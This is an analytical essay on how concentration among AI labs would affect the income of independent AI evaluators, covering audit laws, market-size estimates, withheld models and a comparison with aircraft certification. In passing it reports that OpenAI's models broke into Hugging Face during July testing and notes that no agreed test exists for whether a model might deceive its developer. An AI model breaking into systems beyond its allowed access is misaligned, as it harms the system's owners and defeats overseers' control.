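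The auditor checks whether the developer's internal controls work and whether it has complied with the law, which mainly means publishing and following its own safety framework. The auditor doesn't have to test a model. The framework must describe how the company approaches outside assessments of catastrophic risk, but the law sets no minimum number of them. A company with an undemanding framework could therefore pass its audit without buying any evaluations from METR or SecureBio.

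The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither company may have a financial interest in the other. The law doesn't define "financial interest". An auditor that owned shares in the developer would clearly break the rule, but there might be a dispute over an auditor that ran a joint business with the developer, as Accenture does with Anthropic. The auditor needs experience of employing or contracting people with expertise in frontier model safety, so a large accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

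California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, creates a way for AI auditors to gain state approval, but it doesn't require developers to hire them or undergo an audit. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must set out how an auditor can become an independent verification organisation (IVO), a body that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, but its summary still describes a new state commission that the text doesn't contain.

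The law also gives companies only a limited incentive to buy audits. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system that meets an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A company's lawyers may think that is worth a moderately priced audit, but they can't promise the company that it will win.

Connecticut's pilot gives companies that volunteer a little more. From October 2027 to March 2031, the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs to verify AI models. A verified company can use its verification as evidence when a private party sues it for injury or property damage, but only if the harm falls within what the IVO checked (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). It loses that benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required, and it can't use the verification against the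 state's attorney general. Fathom, a nonprofit that supports IVOs, calls the rule "a meaningful market incentive". The department has to evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, about 15 months after it starts, and there may be no lawsuits to learn from by then.

The Connecticut rules could create steady work for evaluators because the IVO must reassess a model after a material change to its training data, its intended use or the setting in which people use it. A lab that updated its model every few months could need several assessments a year, even if it had no rivals.

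Koivula and Tlaie wrote in July 2025 that the code of practice under the EU's AI Act requires independent assessments in some scenarios. The code covers the most capable models, so it would also bring evaluators work in proportion to the number of developers with such models.

### The federal bill

The most demanding American proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan and several colleagues introduced in July 2026. It was still in committee in the House on the record kept by LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two tiers of developers that would have to hire outsiders, measured over the previous three years:

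| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | A compliance audit every year |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same audit, plus a licensed IVO that reports at least every six months |

The large tier would cover companies that Illinois law does not, such as a lab that spends heavily on research but earns only $100 million a year. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates that the very large tier would include roughly five companies.

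The compliance audit resembles the one in Illinois. The IVO has a harder job, because it must judge whether the developer's safety measures are good enough, which the bill defines as making the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The IVO would have access to unredacted records, systems and staff. It would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, and the developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it plans to fix any problems. If the IVO concluded that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. A developer that broke these rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued, so refusing to hire an IVO could soon cost more than hiring one.

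An IVO could subcontract part of an assessment, so a small evaluator such as SecureBio could earn money from the system without assessing a whole lab. But to get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, and its subcontractors would also have to follow the conflict-of-interest rules. The bill leaves the details to the Commerce Department. A strict definition of independence could exclude firms that earn most of their income from labs, and those firms would most need a new source of income if labs closed.

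Developers would choose their own IVOs, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, so evaluators would still have very few customers. The bill's sponsors seem to have expected problems, since the bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number and independence of IVOs and whether they can meet demand.

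The bill would also replace state audits rather than add to them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the Illinois law among the targets of the ban on new state obligations. Counting both the Illinois audits and the federal ones would therefore overstate the market for required audits.

### A rough size for the required market

The size of this market is roughly

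developers covered × engagements per developer per year × price per engagement.

If the Illinois law covers six developers, the number of serious competitors today, and each buys one audit a year, it would create six engagements a year. If ten developers fall in the federal bill's large tier or above, and five of them are very large, the ten would each buy one compliance audit a year and the five would each also buy two IVO reports, for a total of 20 engagements a year.

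Neither product has a market price yet, so two estimates serve as lower and upper limits. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. At an assumed $50,000 per person per month, a job of that size would cost $1.2 million, which is the lower limit. The upper limit is based on Koivula and Tlaie's suggestion that each leading company pay 0.05% of its AI capital spending into a fund for assessments. In mid-2025 that came to about $10 million to $50 million a year, which they compared to the audit fees of large American companies in the S&P 500. If one engagement cost $10 million, a very large developer would pay $30 million a year under the federal bill, which is within their range.

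| Rule and developers covered | Engagements a year | Total at $1.2 million each | Total at $10 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, six developers | 6 | $7.2 million | $60 million |
| Federal bill, ten developers, five very large | 20 | $24 million | $200 million |
| Federal bill, two very large developers | 6 | $7.2 million | $60 million |
| Federal bill, one very large developer | 3 | $3.6 million | $30 million |

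The range is wide mainly because of the price, and the true figure could exceed it. Anthropic has said it expects to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on its partnership with Accenture, as much as the whole federal market would be worth at the higher price. But that partnership is voluntary and covers much more than an audit, and a company that buys only what the law requires will look for something cheaper.

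Required audits don't depend on competition, since a lone lab would still have to buy them. But the law applies to each developer separately, so the market shrinks as developers disappear, unless auditors charge the remaining ones more. They might, since a lab that had absorbed its competitors' customers would have more systems and staff to examine. With two labs left, the federal bill would be worth $7.2 million to $60 million a year to evaluators, compared with a gap of $31 million to $54 million, so required audits could fill the gap at the upper price but would fall far short at the lower one. With one lab left, they would fill less than half of a $63 million gap even at the upper price.

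The money from required audits would also go to different firms. Arena and Design Arena would get little of it, as with a compulsory fund. Vals AI might sell some tests to an IVO. METR, Apollo and SecureBio have the most relevant skills, but a large accounting or consulting firm could win the contracts and hire their staff. The claim that other buyers would not replace the labs therefore holds up well for Arena and Design Arena. It is weaker for Vals, because businesses would still need to test their AI products, and weakest for safety evaluators, because the law can require their work.

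The White House accord could bring evaluators money sooner than any of these laws, but it is voluntary, so a lab could leave it without breaking the law.

### Public money for public tests

Another way to fill the gap is to pay for tests with public money, on the ground that most people who benefit from a good test never buy it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) formalizes this argument, treating a benchmark score as a model's true quality plus a systematic bias and random noise. The variance of the noise is σ²/B², where B is the benchmark's validity, meaning how well its questions tell the leading models apart. If validity halves, the variance quadruples.

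Evaluations become less valid as AI improves, because a question is most informative when it is about as hard as the best models can manage. Experts have to write harder questions to replace the old ones, and Esposito and Zhang argue that the cost rises faster and faster because these experts are scarce.

A private benchmark maker pays the full cost of a benchmark but collects only a fraction of the benefit, called α. Suppose that spending I million dollars on a benchmark produces 20√I million dollars of total value. Society gains from more spending until I reaches 100, where one more dollar adds one dollar of value. A firm that maximizes its profit spends only 100α² million dollars, which is $9 million if it collects 30% of the value and $4 million if it collects 20%. The figures are made up, but under the model's assumptions any firm with α below 1 will spend too little.

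Under the model, consolidation could also do damage that doesn't show up in evaluators' accounts. Labs are the most willing customers, so if they merged, an evaluator might collect 20% of a test's value instead of 30% and cut its spending by more than half. Everyone else would need the test as much as before, or more if one lab's AI model were in use everywhere. But the model doesn't establish how large α is for any actual firm, and a government could spend too much on a bad benchmark as easily as a private firm could spend too little on a good one.

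The main objection to public funding is that it depends on politics. For example, Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* explains that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created CAISI and that no statute protects it, so a later secretary could close it. The June draft would write CAISI into law, but would authorise money for only three years. The same article reports that the industry objected to the draft's audit rules.

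Required audits are less exposed to politics than grants, because the labs pay for them, but politicians still control the rules. Under the FRONTIER Act, the official in charge of IVOs could raise the thresholds that decide which developers are covered, but could not lower them to cover more. The official must consider which developers actually pose catastrophic risk. Even so, an administration that disliked the system could shrink the market without going back to Congress.

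Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body overseeing IVOs may need protection from political changes, funding limits and the salary caps that apply to government agencies. Salary caps matter because the labs compete for the same experts. Public opinion gives politicians some reason to keep funding the body. In a 2026 Quinnipiac poll that Kalkar and colleagues cite, 86% of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if that slowed development.

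Combining public and industry money can reduce the risk. The Health Effects Institute, which studies the effects of air pollution, is funded jointly by the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor vehicle industry, and separate committees oversee and review its research independently of both. If either the government or the industry turned hostile to a similar institute for AI, the institute could survive on the other's contributions. It would be safer with many companies contributing, because if only one lab paid, its withdrawal would end all the industry funding.

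## What changes if one or two labs dominate

In late 2026, the AI industry looks close to a duopoly of Anthropic and OpenAI by revenue, but more crowded on independent tests. An evaluator's income depends on both how concentrated revenue is and how many developers are competitive on tests.

### The market in late 2026

Anthropic's annualized run rate was about $81 billion on 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was roughly $50 billion in September, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*. If these two labs were the whole market, Anthropic would have about 62% of it by run rate. However, the labs calculate their run rates differently, and investors who applied Anthropic's method to OpenAI had arrived at $70 billion. Actual revenue is more reliable, and PYMNTS's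 *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* gives Anthropic $16.8 billion for the third quarter. Google, Meta and Amazon are hard to include in this comparison because they sell AI alongside much larger businesses.

Business customers have quickly switched their preferred supplier. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in OpenAI, surveyed 100 executives of large companies. Their companies spent about 56% of their model budgets on OpenAI, and the executives expected that share to be 53% in 2026, with 18% each for Anthropic and Google, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. The payments company Ramp tracks mostly American firms and counts how many pay each lab, not how much they pay. On that measure, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in April 2026. By October, 44.8% of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid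 SpaceXAI, which makes xAI's Grok models, according to Kharazian (2026), *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*.

Only 56.8% of the firms paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% (44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8), or half of the paying firms, must have paid both leaders. These customers can move work from one lab to the other without signing up with a new one, which is one reason the leaders still have to compete.

The order of labs on independent rankings depends on the month. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives Arena ratings from March, with Anthropic at 1,503, xAI at 1,495, Google at 1,494, OpenAI at 1,481, Alibaba at 1,449 and DeepSeek at 1,424. Under the Elo formula, Anthropic's model would beat DeepSeek's in about 61% of battles, a clear lead that many users would hardly notice.

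Artificial Analysis measured a wider gap, which closed in the summer. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had models above 50 on its Intelligence Index in early June. By mid-July Moonshot AI, SpaceXAI, Z AI and Meta had joined them, and the top three models were within three points of each other, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Meta has since slipped from 9 points behind the leader in July to 21 behind now. Its best model on Artificial Analysis' *Meta* page, Muse Wonder, scores 44, while PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* puts Claude Fable 5.2 first with 65. Scores from different months aren't comparable, because Artificial Analysis seems to have made the index harder. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51 in July, and the later Muse Spark 1.3 now scores 37.

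Google's position is harder to judge. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls the frontier a "two-horse race" because the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI are tied at about 174 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Yet the model that Fable 5.2 overtook on the Intelligence Index was Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Kharazian expects there to be three main competitors for business customers soon, with SpaceXAI as the third.

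Developers that publish their models' weights trail them. Epoch AI calculates that the best of these models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In a separate Epoch AI comparison, Chinese models, many of them open, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 and never by less than four. Mistral in Paris published its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October. Amazon followed in December with Ergo, which ranks first among American open models on seven coding benchmarks in Amazon's own tests, according to BusinessToday's *Amazon unveils Ergo, its first open weight AI model*.

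### Does the market tend towards monopoly?

Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek concluded in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply it more cheaply than several. Training a model costs a great deal, while serving one more customer costs little. If training cost $10 billion and serving each customer cost $100 a year, a lab with 100 million customers would have to collect $200 from each to cover its costs, while a lab with 20 million would have to collect $600. Vipra and Korinek expected much more intense competition among models behind the frontier.

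The cost side of their argument has held up well, because very few companies could match Anthropic's spending commitments. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030.

The leaders have been less secure than the cost argument suggests. The capability record has passed from one lab to another 12 times since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, according to Globaia, a site that displays Epoch AI's data. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* quotes Kharazian saying that newcomers can displace leaders "in a matter of months". A natural monopoly requires the leader to keep its customers long enough to spread training costs over them. In AI, a rival tends to release a better model before that happens, and several rivals have parent companies that can afford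 years of losses.

The executives' forecast lets us compare today's market with the contest model. Economists measure concentration by squaring each firm's market share and adding up the squares. Dividing 1 by the sum gives the number of equal-sized firms that would make a market just as concentrated. Shares of 53%, 18% and 18% give about 2.9, or roughly three labs. In the contest model, three labs spend 76% as much as eight do, so evaluators may already earn less than they would in a more equal market. They haven't noticed any loss because the AI market grew so quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year.

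### One firm, four markets

Suppose an evaluator earns $100 million a year while eight labs compete. Labs pay it $50 million for comparative work and $20 million for diagnostic work, businesses pay $20 million and governments pay $10 million. Its public site, core staff and new tests cost $45 million a year regardless of sales, and each dollar of revenue adds 45 cents in costs. It makes a profit of $10 million and needs about $82 million in revenue to break even. If revenue falls below that to R, the firm can cover only 0.55 × R of its fixed costs and has to cut the rest.

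The contest model gives the relative income for two equal labs and for one. The other figures here, in millions of dollars, are guesses, and someone else could reasonably choose different ones.

| Market | Comparative | Diagnostic | Businesses | Governments | Total | Fixed costs it can cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight labs | 50 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 100 | 55 |
| Two equal leaders | 29 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 69 | 38 |
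| One leader, trailing open models | 20 | 7 | 35 | 10 | 72 | 40 |
| One lab alone | 0 | 5 | 12 | 20 | 37 | 20 |
| Two labs, one with private models the firm can test | 14 | 15 | 20 | 20 | 69 | 38 |
| Two labs, one with private models the firm can't test | 14 | 5 | 20 | 10 | 49 | 27 |

### Two equal leaders

Dominance by two labs is the case closest to the present, and it would arise if Google and SpaceXAI fell behind. Anthropic and OpenAI are tied on Epoch AI's index, and according to Parekh their top models have the same list price. Each has a strong reason to pay for anything that might put it ahead.

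Each of the eight labs paid $2.5 million for diagnostic work, so two labs would pay $5 million in total at the old rate. The table doubles that to $10 million, assuming that each lab has taken over its former rivals' customers and has more to lose from a fault. The firm then loses $7 million a year until it cuts its fixed costs by about a sixth. It also becomes much more dependent on each lab, whose share of its revenue rises from less than 9% to 28%, well above the 15% at which accountants have to treat dependence on a client as a concern.

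Merging is an obvious response. Two such firms, each with $69 million in revenue, would lose about $14 million between them. If they merged and could run everything on fixed costs of $50 million, they would make a profit of about $26 million on the same revenue. The merged firm would probably lose some revenue, because a lab that paid both firms for two opinions has no reason to pay it twice. But it could lose about a third of the combined revenue and still break even. Merging would make most sense for firms with different strengths, such as a crowd ranking and a firm that writes professional exams, and less sense for two crowd rankings, because the labs need only one.

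The firm could avoid all this if the prize grew. If it doubled, comparative income would be $57 million and total income $97 million, almost as much as with eight labs. Growth has been strong this year but seems to be slowing. In October, AI spending by Ramp's customers rose only 1.65%, and their spending on tokens rose 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. These figures cover one month and mostly American firms, so they are a weak guide to the world market, but an evaluator that planned for the prize to double next year would be taking a large risk.

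The firm could also try to earn more from businesses. To break even without cutting costs, it would need $33 million from them, two-thirds more than before. Vals AI's recent growth makes that seem possible for a firm with a professional product. It would be harder for a firm like Arena, which mostly sells labs the judgements of people who want help with everyday tasks. Arena built BiomedArena with the company DataTecnica, combining its voting method with specialists, and Sacra suggests it could do the same in law, finance or education.

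The two leaders may also be unequal. If one got three times as much effect per dollar as the other, comparative income would be about $21 million instead of $29 million, and the firm would be partway to the next case.

### One leader and a trailing group of open models

If one lab stays well ahead while the others publish weights and compete on price, the leader has little reason to spend on launch-day comparisons that it will win anyway. If each dollar it spends has nine times the effect of its nearest rival's, the evaluation company would earn about $10 million from comparisons in that race under the contest model.

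Developers behind the leader would still compete for customers who want a cheap model or one they can run on their own computers, and Vipra and Korinek expected competition to be fiercest for these customers. If six equal developers competed for a prize a fifth as large as the original, the firm would earn roughly another $10 million under the contest model. That estimate may be too high, because a developer that gives its model away can't earn much directly from winning unless, like Amazon, it also sells the computing power people use to run it.

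The business line does best in this market, because customers have a real choice to make and a lot of money depends on it. Ergo costs about a tenth as much as the closed models it trails, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Enters the Open Model Race With Ergo*. If a company pays the leader $5 million a year and an open model can do half of that work as well at a tenth of the price, switching that half saves $2.25 million a year. But the company first has to find out which half to switch. A public ranking doesn't show this, since an open model might be good enough for sorting customer emails and useless for checking contracts, and the answer may change with every new open model.

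Some of this switching may already be under way. In October, customer service and support accounted for 13.3% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department, up from 0.8% in June, and Kharazian thinks those uses will rely on cheaper and faster models. The leading labs' most capable models still accounted for 69.5% of spending, and a buyer would have to work out how much of that it could move.

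An evaluator would have to choose its business customers carefully. The median firm in Ramp's data spends $16.32 per employee per month on AI, so a company with 200 employees spends about $39,000 a year, less than a $50,000 private test would cost. At the top 1% of firms, the median is $10,200 per employee per month. A company of the same size would spend about $24.5 million a year, and a test that saved it 1% would be worth $245,000. Kharazian says that these heavy spenders account for 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses, and that most are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. The evaluator would therefore replace its dependence on a few labs partly with dependence on a small group of rich, fairly similar customers.

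Open models also create work for evaluators regardless of which lab is ahead. Several cloud companies can sell the same open model at different speeds and prices, sometimes with settings that make it worse. Artificial Analysis already compares such services. A company that runs the model itself is responsible when something goes wrong, and Amazon tells customers who host Ergo themselves that they are responsible for security.

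Firms that sell subscriptions, routing or testing software would do well here. However, an evaluator that moved into routing would compete with OpenRouter, which has its own ranking based partly on the models developers use. Sacra thinks this ranking could become more persuasive than votes. A developer who sees that thousands of others have moved their customer service to a certain model may not need to pay anyone to test it.

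This case assumes that open models stay reasonably close to closed ones. Epoch AI compares the average gap this year to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which is small enough for many jobs. According to Stanford's report, the gap reopened in 2025 after briefly closing the year before. If it kept growing, fewer businesses would ask whether a cheap model was good enough. If business income fell back to $20 million, the firm's total income would be $57 million, enough to cover only $31 million in fixed costs.

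### One lab alone

In the contest model, the firm earns nothing from comparisons when only one lab remains. The lab might pay for a few comparisons between its new model and its old one, but the firm couldn't rely on that income. The table includes an assumed $5 million from the lab for finding faults, twice what it paid when it had rivals. Businesses no longer choose between labs, but they still have to test the products they build, so their spending falls by less than half.

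A lone lab would also have to pay more for each test, because writing a good benchmark costs the same whether one lab or eight use it. If a set of virology questions costs $1 million, eight labs can pay $125,000 each, while a single lab would have to pay the full amount or go without. Esposito and Zhang expect the cost of writing benchmarks to rise as models improve, which would increase a lone lab's bill further.

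Some tests would go out of date more slowly, however. A hospital that wants to know whether a model makes fewer than one serious mistake in 1,000 records needs questions as difficult as its own records, and that difficulty doesn't change when the model improves. An evaluator in a one-lab market would sell more of these tests against fixed standards and fewer rankings.

With a total of $37 million, the firm could cover $20 million in fixed costs, less than half of what it spends now. To keep its present size, it would need about $65 million a year from governments. That is about two-thirds of the total the June draft bill would authorise for CAISI, which would also have other work to fund.

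If one lab dominated, most third-party evaluation companies would shrink a great deal, close, or sell. The most likely buyers are data companies, consulting firms, and the lab, which would no longer have to worry that buying an evaluator would cost it rival labs as customers. An evaluator could also start selling training data, which even a lab without rivals needs, but it would still have only one customer, and that customer could set the price.

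Governments might keep some of these services running. Sacra notes that the French government's compar:IA project already collects people's preferences between models' answers in French, and suggests that Arena could run similar projects for other countries or institutions. If only one lab remained, such a site would have to compare versions of that lab's model or keep using old open models. It might still help a government check whether the only available model worked properly in its language.

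METR and other safety evaluators that live on donations would lose the least income, because donors worried about dangerous AI would have no less reason to give. But they would probably find it harder to get access to models. Today a lab that refuses METR access can expect people to compare it with labs that didn't refuse, and if one or two labs dominated, there would be few or no others to compare it with.

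### A leader that keeps its best models private

In all the cases so far, the lab sells its best model. Anthropic has twice decided not to, at least for a time. In April 2026 it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was so good at hacking. Those organisations used it to find and fix weaknesses in their software. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, but did not release Claude Mythos 5 to the public. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that outsiders therefore couldn't independently evaluate Mythos 5.

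On 30 November, Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, saying that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and has put off training its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI has also held back models. PYMNTS reported that it sells GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers, and BusinessToday reported that it cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't meet its safety standards.

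Public rankings become less informative if one or two labs dominate. Fable 5.2 is first on the Intelligence Index, but nobody outside Anthropic can say how far ahead a private model would be. OpenAI recently published a measure of its own progress called perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Lower is better, and by Parekh's reading of OpenAI's chart, GPT-6.2 Astra is at about 0.76 and an unreleased model is near 0.73. That looks like a meaningful improvement. But OpenAI measured it itself, and because each lab measures perplexity on its own data, the figure can't be used to compare OpenAI's private model with Anthropic's.

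Safeguards can complicate the scores of the models that labs do release. When Fable 5's filters flagged a question as dangerous, Anthropic sent it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, or refused it if the evaluator hadn't turned on this fallback. In Artificial Analysis's tests, about 8% of Intelligence Index tasks went to Opus. Evaluators had to decide whether to count Opus's answers or treat them as failures.

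How an evaluator scores answers from a fallback model can matter more than the difference between labs. Suppose Fable 5 gets 70% right on the 92% of tasks it answers itself, and Opus gets 60% right on the other 8%. The score is 69.2% if the evaluator counts Opus's answers (0.92 × 70 + 0.08 × 60) and 64.4% if it counts them as failures. That is a difference of 4.8 points, while the best two models on the index were one point apart in July. The problem had shrunk by September, at least by one measure. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the fallback produced about 4% of Fable 5.1's output. It had also tested that model for Anthropic before the release, so a lab can withhold a model from the public and still give evaluators access.

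If there are two labs and one keeps its best models private, the illustrative firm's income depends on whether it can test those models. In the table, comparative income halves to $14 million, because there are fewer launches to prepare for and the other lab has an easier target to beat. The withholding lab pays $10 million for diagnostic work instead of $5 million, because it needs to know whether its filters are working, and governments double their spending because they're worried about what they can't see. If the firm can test the private models, it earns $69 million, the same as with two ordinary leaders. If it can't, it earns $49 million, because the extra government money and the withholding lab's testing go elsewhere.

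Arena would probably be unable to test models that labs keep private. Its method is to put a model in front of millions of strangers, and a lab won't do that with a model it thinks could break into their computers. Arena could still rank whatever the labs release. SecureBio, METR and Apollo Research would be better placed if the lab chose them, because they are small enough to work inside a lab and already test unreleased models. The lab could also learn from its approved customers. A bank that uses a private model to look for security holes in its own software is, in effect, testing the model for the lab, and the bank pays its own staff to do it.

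A short pause would do less harm than a policy of secrecy. If one lab stopped all its testing for three months, it would cost the firm about $2.2 million in a market of eight labs and $4.8 million in a market of two. Some of the work would return afterwards. Anthropic's pause might even create some, since its end depends on whether the filters have improved enough, and other labs would find an outsider's judgement of that more convincing than Anthropic's own.

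### Aircraft certification under two large makers

Commercial aviation has been this concentrated for decades. Since Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997, it and Airbus have built nearly all of the world's large airliners. Dave and colleagues name aviation as an industry in which compulsory disclosure, independent audits and incident reports give people more reliable information than private incentives would. No airline can carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator has approved the design. Aircraft checks have therefore continued despite the loss of almost every competitor, which supports the idea that demand for assurance can outlast demand for comparisons.

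It hasn't produced much of a market for independent evaluators, though. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to do much of the work on its behalf. Boeing has had a broad authorisation of this kind since 2009. Boeing pays these employees, and they answer to the FAA for their findings.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The plane had software that could push its nose down because of a single faulty sensor, and Boeing and the FAA both underestimated the danger. The US House transport committee's 2020 report on the crashes criticised the delegation system for its conflicts of interest. It cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the authorised employees who responded had perceived undue pressure.

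Competition made some of this worse. In 2011 American Airlines was about to place a very large order for Airbus's new A320neo, and Boeing responded by putting new engines on its old 737 instead of designing a new plane. Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining their pilots in simulators, and promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if that training proved necessary. Of the smaller markets, the one with two equal leaders was best for the illustrative firm's comparative work, because each lab had so much to gain from being slightly ahead. Being so close also gives each lab a reason to hurry its safety checks, or to pressure whoever does them.

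Congress kept the delegation system after the crashes, but a law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who do the delegated work and bans manufacturers from interfering with them. In 2019, the FAA had already stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft. It let Boeing resume in September 2025, with the FAA and Boeing issuing certificates in alternate weeks.

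If a government licensed AI models in the same way, the illustrative firm might get very little of the work. The regulator would hire some of its staff, the labs would hire others as authorised employees, and the firm would get only the work that neither could do. Embedded evaluators have an advantage over FAA-authorised engineers because an outside organisation employs them. But they lack the regulatory authority that lets those engineers, at least on paper, stop an approval.

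The comparison with aviation fails mainly because an aircraft has to fly to be useful, and it can't fly commercially without approval. A lab can use an unreleased model for its own research, or to write its own software, without anyone's approval. A licence required only at release would not have covered the testing in July during which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

Aircraft designs also last for decades, while labs replace their models every few months. The FAA took about five years to certify the MAX, and an AI model would be out of use before a review that long ended. Aviation also has agreed safety tests, such as bending a wing under one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, but there is no agreed test for whether a model might deceive its developer.

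Crashes are public, and other countries' regulators can act on them. China grounded the MAX within a day of the second crash, and Europe followed before the United States did. Airbus's and Boeing's main regulators are also on different continents, so neither maker can rely on a single government's opinion. But Anthropic and OpenAI are both American companies. The most serious failures of a private model might also happen inside the lab, where only its own staff and any embedded evaluators would see them.
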